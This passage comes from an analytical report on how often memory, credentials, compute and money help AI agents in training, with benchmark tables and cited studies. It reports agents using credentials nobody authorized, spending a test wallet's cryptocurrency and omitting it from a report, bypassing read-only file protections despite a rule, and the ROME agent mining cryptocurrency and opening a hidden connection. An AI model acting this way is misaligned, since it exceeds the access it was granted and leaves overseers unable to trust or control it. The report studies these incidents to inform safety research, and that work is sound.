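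General lessons from past work are less reliable than specific facts. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested such lessons on eight sets of tasks, including text games, everyday apps and retail customer service. An agent without memory averaged 79.5, and three existing memory methods averaged only slightly more, between 80.3 and 81.7. The team's own system, which let the agent check each lesson against the record of the attempt it came from, averaged 90.2. In customer service, the agent without memory scored 86.8, the existing methods scored slightly lower, and the new system scored 88.2, a gain over no memory that could easily be due to chance.

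Lee and colleagues also looked at 355 failures on tasks that the agent had solved three times out of three without memory. A language model judged that 52% of them resulted from a stored lesson the agent had followed, most often a wrong one. Many of the others may have been due to chance, because the agent failed 9.7% of the tasks it usually solved when the researchers reran it without memory.

Repeatedly rewriting stored notes can make them less useful. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 update its lessons after each of 19 visual puzzles it could already solve, with the correct solutions available. After ten rounds, it solved only about 53% of the same puzzles. They also let four models manage their own memory files over 400 steps. All four improved at first and then declined, and three finished no better than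 without memory. GPT-5.5, for example, went from 78% to 80% and then to 68%. Keeping the original records instead of rewriting them avoided much of the decline. More record-keeping therefore doesn't always help, and a training task with a long enough series of episodes could teach an agent when to stop.

### Keeping records for their own sake

An agent that valued records for their own sake would keep some that nobody needed. It might start a log for a two-step task or keep updating its notes after submitting the answer. A useless-resource test could give it one more turn to save notes, with a small score penalty, just before the software erased the files. The Instrumental Choices benchmark, which tests for this sort of excess, includes a task with hidden notes.

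When Luo and colleagues allowed the fully trained agent to use only the continuation file, it kept trying to write other files, and its success in shopping fell from 97.1% to zero. This looks more like a fixed habit than a goal of keeping notes. Those notes had been useful in training, and an agent that cared about the records could have put them in the permitted file, as an agent trained under the restriction learned to do.

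Valuing records also differs from valuing one's own survival across sessions. An agent that only wanted its records kept would have no reason to resist shutdown if another system preserved them. Agents that wanted to persist might keep notes too, but mainly to pass their plans on to the next session. A tester could distinguish the two motives by offering a choice between shutting down with the records intact and continuing with an empty memory.

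Most short episodes fit easily in the context window, so training on them should discourage needless notes. This effect should be weak if writing an extra file, like reading one, takes the agent little effort.

### The estimate

The table shows estimates of how often notes or summaries written during an episode raise the chance of success, whether the software prompts the agent to write them or the agent decides to. The estimates assume context windows of about 64,000 to 200,000 tokens.

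| Family | Share of tasks | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 10–40% | compaction experiments; records of real use |
| Terminal work | 10–40% | compaction experiments |
| Web and computer use | 5–20% | episode lengths; one experiment with linked purchases |
| Customer service | 0–10% | episode lengths |
| Search and research | 20–50% | episode lengths; one developer's internal test |
| Office workflows | 5–20% | episode lengths |
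| Machine-learning engineering | 20–60% | one training experiment |
| Business simulation | 80–100% | one benchmark's description |

Weighting these ranges by the task counts published for MiMo-V2-Flash, and using the office figures for its synthetic applications, suggests that stored notes and memory help in about 14–42% of tasks overall. That is far below the 90% or more for gathering task information, but the share will rise if the length of training tasks grows faster than context windows.

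The agent probably has to choose to write the notes in only 5–20% of agentic tasks, because software triggers most compaction. Luo and colleagues observed optional notes in about a fifth of episodes, in environments they had designed to require memory. Memory from earlier episodes probably helps in fewer than 5% of training tasks. This last estimate rests mainly on the fact that attempts normally start afresh, and it could be too low for developers that train on linked sessions. Products already create some demand for such training. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes agents that keep files between sessions and share what they learn with one another.

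## How often do credentials and permissions help?

An agent may know which record to change in a database but lack the access to change it. A credential is a password, key or token that shows a computer system which account is making a request. A permission is something the system lets that account do, such as reading a file or issuing a refund. Authorization concerns what the people in charge want the agent to do. If an agent finds an administrator's password in a configuration file and logs in with it, it has a credential and the administrator's permissions, but nobody has authorized it to use them.

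A grader that checks only the final state of a system gives the same score to an agent that used its own account and to one that borrowed a colleague's. Real software can also fail to check permissions. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* describes a gym's service that didn't check whether users owned the records they acted on. Claude Opus 4.6 exploited the flaw in 9 of 10 tests.

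### How public environments arrange access

In AppWorld, the agent has to get its own access to apps. The environment simulates nine everyday apps, including Amazon, Spotify and Venmo, and the agent works for one of about 100 fictitious people. The agent normally starts by calling a helper app that returns that person's stored passwords. It then logs in to the app it needs, receives an access token, and attaches the token to later requests.

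The agent rarely has to discover this procedure. *PORA* (2026), which trains agents to decide when to reason at length, states in its prompt that most apps need a login first. *DRACO* (2026), another paper on training, includes an example of looking up the passwords in its prompt. Agents can also learn to look up passwords by imitation. *JudgeMix* (2026) creates training data by having a judge reject a model's bad steps and an expert model replace them. In one example, the judge rejects a guessed login and the expert looks up the stored passwords instead.

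In AppWorld, one lookup returns the passwords for all the apps, so an agent that only needs Spotify also receives the password for a payment app. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) explains that AppWorld's graders check for unexpected changes to the apps' data. Reading an extra password doesn't change that data, so it doesn't lower the score.

The retail customer service agent in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) can use the shop's database from the start, but its written policy requires it to identify every customer by email address, or by name and postal code, and to get an explicit "yes" before changing an order. The software enforces little of this. The exchange tool checks that the order has arrived and that the payment method belongs to the customer, but not that the agent has verified the customer's identity. The reward depends only on the final database and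 on whether the agent gave the customer the required information. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could therefore return an item without the customer's confirmation and still get the full reward.

*WebArena* (2023) logs every user in automatically with a stored cookie and fixes what each account can do. On the shop's administration site, for instance, the agent acts as an owner who can read and change everything. REAL, a set of 11 replica websites, also starts with the agent logged in.

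Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WebHarbor*, built 153 replica websites partly because other collections contained so few logins. Five of the seven other collections they compared never require the agent to log in through the website. In their own collection, 1,117 of 3,518 tasks require such a login, though the instructions for writing these tasks call for including the username and password in the task's text.

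Office environments imitate software that normally requires an account. *TheAgentCompany* (2024) simulates a startup with code hosting, shared files, project management and chat. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has copies of an email service, a bank's website, an expense tracker and a customer database. An agent needs an account to do anything in these programs, whether the environment logs it in or leaves it to log in itself.

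In coding containers, by contrast, the agent starts with the permissions it needs. It gets a shell and a copy of the repository, and it must be able to edit files and run tests to do the task. Docker, the most common container software, runs programs as the administrator by default, so an agent often already has administrator permissions inside its container.

The table shows how many tasks include a step for getting access or approval.

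| Environment | Step the agent must take | Tasks with this step |
|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | look up a password and log in | most of 750 |
| AppWorld-UL | ask the user to confirm an action | at least 126 of 516 (24%) |
| τ-bench, retail | verify the customer | all 115 |
| τ-bench, airline | get the customer's user ID before booking, changing or canceling | most of 50 |
| WebHarbor | log in with a supplied password | 1,117 of 3,518 (32%) |
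| WebArena | none, by default | 0 |

A language model classified the tasks for the WebHarbor count. The AppWorld-UL count includes 102 tasks that require only confirmation and 24 that combine it with two other kinds of question. Some of the remaining tasks must involve confirmation too, so the true share is higher.

### Why one login can matter so much

A missing login can make a task impossible, whereas most other information only makes success a little more likely. *ACON* (2025) reproduces a failed AppWorld run in which the agent looked up the stored passwords but never obtained a working token, so the file app kept rejecting its requests regardless of what else the agent knew about the task.

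Access also stays useful after an agent gets it. *Position: Agentic Evolution is the Path to Evolving LLMs* (2026) reports that the average AppWorld task involves 1.8 apps and 9.5 different functions, so one or two logins make many of the later steps possible.

Agents lose more without automatic access when access is harder to get. Most can easily enter a password they are given, but finding one can be hard. Wang and colleagues tested four versions of a small model on 226 WebArena tasks, first with automatic login and then with the username and password in the task description. Success fell by 1.8 to 4.9 percentage points, or roughly a tenth to a fifth of the tasks each model had been completing. When Song and colleagues hid the password on another page, GPT-4o-mini never logged in.

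Outside training, most useful tools need a credential. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source programs that connect models to tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. The analysis found that 88% of these programs require credentials. People usually enter them when they install the tool, so the figure is weak evidence of how often an agent must look for credentials itself.

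### Why training seldom reinforces looking for access

Developers have good reasons to supply access. They want every attempt to start from the same state, and they usually want to train agents on the work that comes after the login. An agent could also do damage with real accounts, and many live websites try to block automated visitors. Wang and colleagues found that bot detection blocked about 38% of the tasks in one benchmark that uses live sites.

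When login is automatic, GRPO has no search for credentials to reinforce, as with any supplied resource. AppWorld is a milder case because its agents have to log in, but if the prompt describes the procedure, nearly all attempts will follow it. The attempts differ in whether they follow it correctly, so training mostly improves the agent's skill at logging in.

The WebHarbor training run fits this description. The trained model did 13.3 percentage points better on tasks with a login than a similar model trained on live websites, where logins are rare. Wang and colleagues also point out that its performance fell less than the other model's when they switched off WebArena's automatic login. That comparison is weak, because the drops differed by only two tasks out of 226, and the original model's performance, before any of this training, fell least. In any case, the agent was learning to use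 passwords that its instructions contained, which is different from learning to search for passwords and even more different from wanting them.

Training is most likely to reinforce searching for credentials when the agent's own account can't complete the task and looking for other access sometimes works. Developers don't usually set such tasks on purpose, but broken permissions and missing passwords can create them.

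### Credentials that agents were not given

Developers have nonetheless reported several cases in which agents used access that nobody meant them to have. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6, it found more "overly agentic behavior" in computer use, though the model's overall rate of misaligned behavior was about as low as its predecessor's. In a report quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*, the company also mentioned "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" during internal use.

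OpenAI has disclosed several cases. In one, a user asked GPT-5.6 Sol only to keep a job running, and when the job stalled, the model copied access tokens to another machine to restart it (GPT-5.6 Sol system card, summarized in Lim and Neo, 2026, *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*). After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI said that an agent had also used exposed credentials to enter other online accounts (Lacsina, *OpenAI says rogue AI agent accessed more services after Hugging Face incident*). Another agent spent cryptocurrency from a test wallet without permission and left this out of its report (Ofonagoro, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission*).

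Google's Gemini gained access to real companies' protected systems in three cases described in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026), a review of such incidents. In one, a fictional target shared its name with a real company, and Gemini guessed a password. In the other two, it used credentials it had found in public code repositories. Google said that Gemini stopped each time, though only after it had gained access.

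None of these incident reports gives a rate. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) comes closer. Its agents worked through restricted accounts on databases that also contained an administrator's password. Over 4,032 trials:

- 106 agents saw the password.
- 24 of these used it.

Agents used the password in 0.6% of all trials, but in 23% of those in which they saw it. All 24 cases involved two small open models, so larger models may behave differently. Eighteen occurred in a single task, where the restricted account lacked permission for the change the agent had been told to make. In another task, none of the 288 agents saw or used the password. In 127 of those trials, the agent instead guessed the name of a more powerful account and tried to connect as that, but the database refused every time.

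Lim and Neo tested stronger models in continuations of real coding sessions, with another model playing both the user and the computer. In one scenario, the system rejects the user's credential when the agent tries to submit code, and a colleague's working credential is nearby. Three models each used the colleague's credential in 1 to 6 of their 100 sessions. The rate among agents that saw the credential must be higher, because in some sessions it never came up. DeepSeek V4 Pro used it most often, but the numbers are so small that the order of the models could be due to chance. In one session it noted that switching accounts "might be risky", switched anyway, submitted the code and then switched back. When the user objected and asked whether it could withdraw the submission, it used the colleague's account again to withdraw it.

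An agent that hands an account back as soon as it finishes doesn't seem to want the account for itself. In the database study too, nearly every use of the administrator's password came after a refusal. The agents were mostly trying to finish a blocked task, as one would expect if credentials are still only a means to an end. The report of aggressive token acquisition is harder to interpret without knowing whether the tokens served any purpose. Agents may also collect credentials they never use, since monitoring is less likely to flag an agent that reads a spare password than one that breaks in somewhere. A useless-resource test would be more informative, and the Instrumental Choices benchmark includes a task with an elevated account.

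### Rewarding an agent for stopping or asking

Some environments make authorization part of the score. In AppWorld-UL, the user may want to approve a purchase if the price has gone up, and an agent that buys the item without asking fails even if the user would have agreed. On tasks that required only confirmation, the best model, Qwen 3.7 Max, succeeded 68% of the time. The score doesn't penalize unnecessary questions, so training on it could produce an agent that asks too often.

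*SudoBench* (2026) has 45 pairs of scenarios for each type of attack, and the agent should act in only one scenario of each pair. For example, it should fetch a client's file for someone who works with that client, but not for a colleague who works with a different one. In *FraudBench* (2026), a caller tries to trick a bank's agent, which may have to refuse the request or pass it to a human. Even τ-bench, whose grader doesn't detect many errors, penalizes an agent that changes a ticket against the airline's rules, because the change leaves the database in the wrong state.

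Pairing scenarios where an agent should carry out a request with scenarios where it should refuse is especially useful for training. If the agent saw only requests it should carry out, training would always reward using its access and never reinforce declining. These works are benchmarks, and it is not publicly known how much the leading laboratories train on anything similar.

A clear rule can make a large difference even without further training. In another of Lim and Neo's scenarios, the agent needed to edit a file that turned out to be read-only. The three models got around the protection in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions. When the researchers added a project rule against editing such files or changing their permissions, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never got around the protection, which suggests that they had previously taken it for a fault. Kimi K3 still got around the protection in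 13 sessions, and in one of these it called the rule "a hard constraint" before looking for a way past it. Its developer, Moonshot AI, suspects that training on long tasks has made the model too proactive.

### The estimate

Nearly every agentic task depends on some permission, since the agent must be allowed to run its tools. The table estimates how often the agent must take steps to get access or approval.

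| Family | Log in or find a credential | Verify a person or get approval | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0–5% | 0–5% | how containers work |
| Terminal work | 0–10% | 0–5% | task descriptions |
| Web and computer use | 10–35% | 5–20% | one count of tasks; a comparison of eight collections |
| Customer service | 0–10% | 80–100% | one benchmark's policies |
| Search and research | 0–1% | 0–1% | tools that read public pages |
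| Office workflows | 10–50% | 5–25% | AppWorld and AppWorld-UL |
| Machine-learning engineering | 0–10% | 0–5% | little direct evidence |
| Business simulation | 0–10% | 0–10% | one benchmark's description |

If we take the task counts published for MiMo-V2-Flash and apply the terminal range to its coding tasks and the office range to its synthetic applications, an agent would have to log in or find a credential in about 2–12% of tasks, and verify someone or get approval in about 1–6%. Both figures would be higher for a developer that trains heavily on websites, office software or customer service. In most tasks with a login, the prompt includes the password or its location. In probably fewer than 2% of all tasks, an agent could gain by finding a credential that nobody pointed it to. This last figure is a guess that depends mostly on how many tasks have permissions that their designers set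 wrongly.

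## How often does more compute help?

An agent with all the access it needs may still fail because it acts on its first idea, runs out of time or has no processor fast enough to test its work. More compute can help with each problem, but it comes in four forms:

- Longer thinking: the model writes more text to itself before it acts.
- Parallel work: the agent makes several attempts, or launches sub-agents (further copies of a model) to handle parts of the task.
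- Wall-clock time: the episode lasts longer.
- Directed hardware: the agent decides what to run on a processor, such as a graphics processor (GPU) for training a small model.

A model can think for longer by writing more, but the environment usually fixes the time limit and the hardware.

### Longer thinking

Reinforcement learning can lengthen a model's thinking without rewarding length. In the best-known early example, DeepSeek's R1-Zero from January 2025, responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward depended only on correct answers and their format. If longer attempts at a problem succeed more often than shorter ones, they get higher advantages on average, so the model learns to write more.

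Training can also make a model think less. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) describes a model trained to answer questions about sound recordings. Under ordinary GRPO, its responses shrank almost to nothing because terse answers were enough to earn the reward. When the reward also used grading criteria but had no length penalty, the responses kept growing until training became unstable.

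Developers pay for every token, so many of them penalize length. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) sets out one method, in which a wrong answer gets 0 and

reward for a correct answer = 1 − *α* × *σ*((length − mean) / standard deviation)

The mean and standard deviation are those of the lengths of the correct answers to the same question, *σ* converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and *α* sets the strength of the penalty. If *α* is 0.2, a correct answer one standard deviation longer than average earns 0.85, and one that is one standard deviation shorter earns 0.95. Because these rewards differ even when every attempt is correct, the model learns to think less on tasks it always solves, from which it would otherwise learn nothing.

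A length penalty can also remove thinking the model needs. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) reports that simply combining such a penalty with a reward for correctness often lowers performance, partly because the penalty doesn't match the question's difficulty. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) therefore weakens the length penalty on correct answers when the model seldom gets the question right.

According to Moonshot AI's technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026), models trained under rigid length limits often failed to use extra tokens later, even on hard problems. The company's solution alternates between two training phases. In one, on problems the model already solves often enough, a correct answer gets no reward if it exceeds a length budget based on earlier correct answers. In the other, the model can write up to the normal maximum. This shortened responses by 25–30% with almost no loss of performance,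 and much of the removed text was repeated checking and mechanical calculation. A model may therefore need to think on most tasks and still gain little from its last few thousand tokens.

Some developers reward length directly. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) compares short and long responses to each question. Where the long ones are more accurate, it adds a bonus equal to each response's length as a fraction of the maximum. On such a question, a wrong answer of maximum length scores 1 out of a possible 2, while a correct answer a tenth as long scores 1.1. This scheme rewards the means as well as the end, which resembles the mistake that Marklund and colleagues analyzed.

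Evidence from agentic tasks is mixed. In *ResearchGym* (2026), where agents do machine-learning research, runs with fewer tool calls per token tended to do better (correlation −0.47), as one would expect if thinking between actions helps. But *Let It Flow* (2025), which describes an agent called ROME, found that imitating verbose or self-contradictory reasoning made a model less efficient and worse at using tools.

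### Parallel attempts and sub-agents

If an agent succeeds on 30% of independent attempts, the chance that at least one of four succeeds is 1 − 0.7<sup>4</sup>, or 76%. The agent benefits only if it can tell which attempt worked. If the tests are hidden and it has to pick an attempt at random, its chance stays at 30%. In some environments, the agent doesn't need to know which attempt was best. In *Infrathon* (2026), agents speed up the software that runs AI models, and the final score is that of their best submission, so an extra submission can't lower it.

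Sub-agents divide a task instead of repeating it. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5 to do this with a main agent that decides when to launch sub-agents and what to assign them. Only the main agent learns, while the sub-agents' weights stay fixed. Its reward is

*r* = *r*<sub>task</sub> + *λ*<sub>1</sub> × *r*<sub>parallel</sub> + *λ*<sub>2</sub> × *r*<sub>finish</sub>

The first term scores the result. The second rewards launching sub-agents, because the main agent could otherwise learn to do everything itself. The third rewards sub-agents for finishing their assignments, because the main agent could otherwise collect the second reward by launching sub-agents with nothing useful to do. Both *λ*s fall to zero during training, so by the end the reward depends only on the result.

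Moonshot also limits episodes by "critical steps", which count only the longest-running sub-agent in each group. If the main agent uses one step to launch three sub-agents that take 10, 12 and 20 steps, the total is 21 rather than 43. Dividing the work well therefore saves steps, but an extra sub-agent that does nothing useful uses up almost none of the limit if it finishes before the others. Moonshot chose training tasks that a single agent would struggle to finish within the limits, and the amount of parallel work rose gradually during training.

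| Benchmark | Single agent | With sub-agents |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6% | 78.4% |
| WideSearch (broad information gathering) | 72.7% | 79.0% |
| Moonshot's own benchmark of large tasks | 41.6% | 58.3% |

More compute may explain only a small part of the BrowseComp gain. Each sub-agent starts with an empty context window, and a single agent that cleared its context when it filled up scored 74.9%, 3.5 points below the group. Moonshot designed its own benchmark to favor parallel work, so the gain there is weak evidence of a gain on ordinary tasks. The clearest benefit was speed, since the group reached a given score on WideSearch 3 to 4.5 times faster.

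Outsiders can't easily check these results because Moonshot has not disclosed enough to reproduce the training, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026). A direct reward for launching sub-agents isn't always necessary, since a later system, described in *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026), trains the main agent and sub-agents together and rewards only the final outcome. Running more sub-agents at once doesn't always save more time. When *SwarmBench* (2026) compared models as main agents, Kimi K2.5 had the most sub-agents running at once, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved at least as much time with slightly fewer.

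### More time

Extra time helps most when an agent has to run something to learn whether its work is good. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), agents write training tasks that should be neither too easy nor too hard for another model. Kimi K3's average score rose from 0.184 with 45 minutes to 0.541 with 180 minutes. The agent could find out how hard a draft task was only by having the other model attempt it.

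Machine-learning engineering has the same feature, because an agent must train a model to see how well it performs. MLE-bench, the standard benchmark, consists of 75 past competitions from the website Kaggle, and an agent wins a medal if its score would have earned one. Agents using the system in *ScienceFlow* (2026) had won medals in 35 competitions after four hours and 54 by the end of their runs. These counts use the best result across several runs, so they overstate what a single run would achieve. In ResearchGym, most of the improvement came early and performance usually leveled off after about nine hours. Agents then spent much of their time on retries, debugging and similar experiments.

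Differences between systems can easily outweigh differences in time. A comparison in *Operand Quant* (2025) gives the following results for MLE-bench in September 2025.

| Agent | Hours per competition | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Operand Quant | 24 | 39.6% |
| InternAgent | 12 | 36.4% |
| R&D-Agent with GPT-5 | 12 | 35.1% |
| Neo | 36 | 34.2% |
| R&D-Agent with o3 and GPT-4.1 | 24 | 30.2% |

Stored knowledge can partly replace time. *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026) describes an agent that accumulates skills from earlier work. With 12 hours per competition, it won medals in 17 of the 22 competitions in the benchmark's easier subset, about as many as leading agents won with 24 hours.

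Reasoning can use up time that an agent needs for experiments. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) ran an agent called MLEvolve, which tries many programs in turn, on 30 MLE-bench competitions with a 24-hour limit. At the model's maximum reasoning setting, the agent won no medals, while at the medium setting it won medals in 25% of cases. Its programs contained errors about as often at both settings, but at the medium setting it had time to try far more programs.

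Agents can learn to use time well if their training reward accounts for it. In *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026), agents trained this way scored 19.2% higher on average at the final time limit than agents trained on the score alone. That average covers 22 tasks and excludes the ones with the largest and smallest improvements.

Extra time helps more often when a task has no natural end. In RE-Bench, a set of six machine-learning research tasks, people had eight hours and instructions to get the highest score they could, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). An agent can use extra time to keep improving its score on such tasks, but more time doesn't help with a bug fix that already passes every test.

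### Hardware the agent directs

Environments for machine-learning work normally supply the hardware. In *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026), for example, each agent gets one GPU for 24 hours. It decides what to run but has no legitimate way to get a second GPU.

Agents that use more of the compute available to them sometimes do better. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared 312 runs of coding agents and found a correlation of 0.55 between compute used and score among runs with the same agent and model. This may be partly because agents continued when their search was already going well. The correlation was weaker among runs that used most of their budget.

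Other studies found little or no benefit. Every agent in *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) had access to a GPU while predicting scientific measurements, but the share of runs that used it ranged from 7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro to 52% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Runs that used it scored 0.035 higher than comparable runs that did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The GPU sped up simulations but did not make them predict the real measurements any better.

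The largest test, *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), gave ten agents six days and 1,000 GPU-hours each to turn the same base model into a useful assistant. The number of GPU-hours an agent used had almost no correlation with benchmark progress (−0.01) and a weak negative one with human ratings (−0.21), although with only ten agents even a moderate correlation could be due to chance. Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped after 12 hours, having used 19 GPU-hours, and people preferred its model to two that had used about 1,000 GPU-hours each. Training a model requires some GPU time, so these results concern only the benefit of using more.

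The agents left about 31% of their GPU-hours unused in the first stage and 43% in a second, shorter one, although using them would not have lowered their scores. An agent that valued GPU time for its own sake would have had reason to use it all. The agents were much less restrained with ordinary memory, which didn't count against their budgets. In one 24-hour period, eight of them submitted 427 jobs that reserved more than 64 GB per GPU. One agent's reservations left four GPUs idle and blocked another agent's job. When Huang and colleagues limited memory to 64 GB per GPU, Grok 4.7 switched its evaluation jobs within a minute from one GPU with 80 GB to two GPUs with 120 GB.

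Agents reserved more memory when they weren't charged for it. This is a sensible precaution, since a job that runs out of memory fails, but it could also be a habit. Coding agents similarly read unnecessary files when there is little penalty for doing so.

Agents also waste hardware through poor planning. *ComputeWise* (2026) found that agents typically took 1.44 times as long to reach a well-supported answer as a comparison schedule did. Waste had persisted in all nine of its tasks, so the figure doesn't show how common waste is in general.

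### Does training on one form carry over to another?

Training reinforces longer thinking more often than any other form of compute use, but we can infer little from it about the others. To think longer, a model only has to continue writing, without acquiring anything or taking it from anyone else. Training can reinforce this without the model representing processors or time as resources. An agent that wants hardware has to find out what is available and reserve it, and reinforcing longer thinking teaches neither step.

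Sub-agents are closer to hardware, since the main agent launches them and decides how many to use. If training rewarded using more of them across many tasks, it might reinforce a general tendency to command more computing power. Mallen's argument that training favors general motivations supports this, but only if the model represents a long chain of reasoning, a group of sub-agents and a reserved GPU as the same sort of thing. It might, because its training text contains a great deal about compute improving AI systems.

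A developer could test this by training two copies of a model to think for different lengths of time and then comparing how much unnecessary hardware each reserves. The Instrumental Choices benchmark includes a processor-quota task that the developer could use for this comparison.

### The ROME incident

One agent did use hardware for something other than its tasks during training. *Let It Flow* reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from servers where researchers were training the agent, ROME. The researchers matched the alerts to episodes in which ROME had used tools and run code. In some, it had used GPUs to mine cryptocurrency, and in one it had opened a hidden connection to an outside machine. No prompt had asked for either action, and the tasks required neither. The researchers call these actions "instrumental side effects" of tool use under reinforcement learning.

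In the training method the team describes, an attempt earned a positive reward only if it passed all of the task's tests, which the agent couldn't see. Mining would not help code pass a test, so it could not have raised the reward directly. Training could still have reinforced mining by accident, because the algorithm strengthens every tool-using segment of a successful attempt, including any that mined, with more weight on later segments. The team added safety data to its training in response to the incident, so the rewards at the time of the mining may have differed somewhat from those in the final method.

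The mining was instrumental only if it served some further purpose, and the published evidence doesn't identify one. The team found no clear pattern in when the violations occurred, and reports neither the number of episodes nor the agent's reasoning. The agent may have been imitating its training text, which contains many accounts of attackers mining on other people's servers. Mining uses up compute to produce money, so if the agent had a goal, it may have been money rather than compute, though money can buy compute.

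The public account relies on the team's own description. Axios reported in *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* that neither the team nor Alibaba immediately responded to requests for comment. The incident shows that an agent in training can divert hardware even when its task gives it no reason to, but it doesn't show how often this happens or whether the agent valued the hardware.

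### The estimate

The table estimates how often each form of compute raises the chance of success. It compares thinking with acting immediately, parallel work with one agent making one attempt, twice the usual time limit with the usual limit, and control of a GPU or similar processor with access to only an ordinary container.

| Family | Thinking | Parallel work | More time | Directed hardware | Basis |
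|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 60–90% | 10–30% | 5–20% | 0–5% | studies of reasoning length; records of compute use |
| Terminal work | 60–90% | 10–30% | 10–30% | 0–10% | task descriptions |
| Web and computer use | 40–80% | 0–10% | 5–15% | 0–1% | task descriptions |
| Customer service | 40–80% | 0–5% | 0–5% | 0–1% | task descriptions |
| Search and research | 60–90% | 20–50% | 10–30% | 0–1% | one developer's comparison of single agents and groups |
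| Office workflows | 50–80% | 5–20% | 5–20% | 0–1% | task descriptions |
| Machine-learning engineering | 80–100% | 50–80% | 50–90% | 60–100% | scores at different time limits; task descriptions |
| Business simulation | 60–90% | 0–10% | 0–10% | 0–1% | one benchmark's description |

These ranges average about 58–88% for thinking, 14–38% for parallel work, 7–25% for more time and 0–3% for directed hardware when weighted by the task counts published for MiMo-V2-Flash. This average uses the office figures for that model's synthetic applications. The hardware figure would rise quickly if a developer trained on many machine-learning tasks, which the MiMo-V2-Flash counts don't include. The thinking figure is the best supported, though much of its evidence comes from mathematics and other questions without tools.

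An agent seldom has to seek more compute of any kind. It can think at any time, and it can launch sub-agents only where the software allows it. Time limits and hardware are usually fixed, so getting more of either probably helps in fewer than 1% of training tasks. This figure is a guess based on how developers set up their environments.

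## How often does money help?

Money can buy most of the other resources, including compute, paid data and access to online services. But most training environments have nothing for sale, so an agent repairing code in a container gains nothing from a full bank account. Where money does appear, it can play three roles:

- Score: a program judges the agent by how much money it has or earns.
- Constraint: the agent has to stay within a budget.
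- Means: the agent can spend money now to achieve more later.

We can tell these apart by imagining that the agent starts with an extra $100. If money is only a score, the result rises by $100 and nothing else changes. If it is only a constraint, the agent can afford more options but gets no credit for unspent money. If it is a means, a capable agent can turn the $100 into something worth more. Money is instrumentally useful in the ordinary sense only when it is a means.

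### Prices, budgets and capital

SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's 2025 benchmark, has more than 1,400 freelance software jobs with a combined price of $1 million. A model "earns" the price of a job if its work passes, but it can't spend what it earns, so the dollar values only label the tasks. Even if GRPO used the price as the reward, a success on a $50 job would have the same advantage as one on a $32,000 job when two of eight attempts succeed on each, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the price.

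Shopping tasks mostly use money as a constraint. In WebShop, the agent gets a description of a product and a maximum price. If it buys the right kind of product, its reward is the share of requirements the product meets, with the price limit counting as one. If the request lists three features and a size, an item that has all of them but costs too much scores 4/5. Under a $50 limit, an item at $20 scores no better than one at $49, so training doesn't reinforce saving money.

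Customer service agents handle other people's money. In τ-bench, for example, a customer who exchanges an item for a more expensive one and pays by gift card needs enough on the card to cover the difference. A larger balance would make some of these tasks easier, but the agent can't add to it.

Business simulations combine all three roles. *AutoVend* (2026) introduces one such simulation and lists others in which agents run online stores, a supermarket or a vending machine. An agent's score depends mainly on its economic results over the whole run, and each purchase affects its stock and cash long afterward.

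| Setting | Score | Constraint | Means |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer | yes | no | no |
| WebShop | no | yes | no |
| τ-bench | no | yes | no |
| Vending-Bench and similar simulations | yes | yes | yes |
| Real shops run by agents | usually | yes | yes |

### A year with one vending machine

Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025) introduced the best-known simulation, in which an agent runs a vending machine, and described acquiring capital as a capability with both beneficial and harmful uses. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* extends the simulation to a full year. The agent starts with $500, looks for suppliers on the internet and orders from them by email. Sales depend on price, weather, season and day of the week. The machine's location costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent misses more than ten daily payments in a row. Some suppliers overcharge, deliver something other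 than what they promised or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds.

The agent's prompt states that only its bank balance at the end of the year counts, so unsold stock is worth nothing. The agent has to spend money to earn it. If it buys 500 cans for $1 each and sells them for $2 each, it turns $500 into $1,000. But a single machine can sell only so many cans a day. Once the agent can afford to keep the machine full and place orders large enough for wholesale prices, more money adds to its score but doesn't help it earn much more. Capital is therefore most useful early in the year, when one bad purchase can leave the machine empty.

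The table gives selected results up to mid-November 2026, with the developer's charges for running the model where Andon Labs has stated them.

| Model | Average final balance | Charges per run |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $810 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $104 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | – |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | – |
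| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $476 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2,992 | – |

Gemini's lead over Astra is small compared with the variation between runs, since Andon Labs gives a margin of ±$1,074 for Astra.

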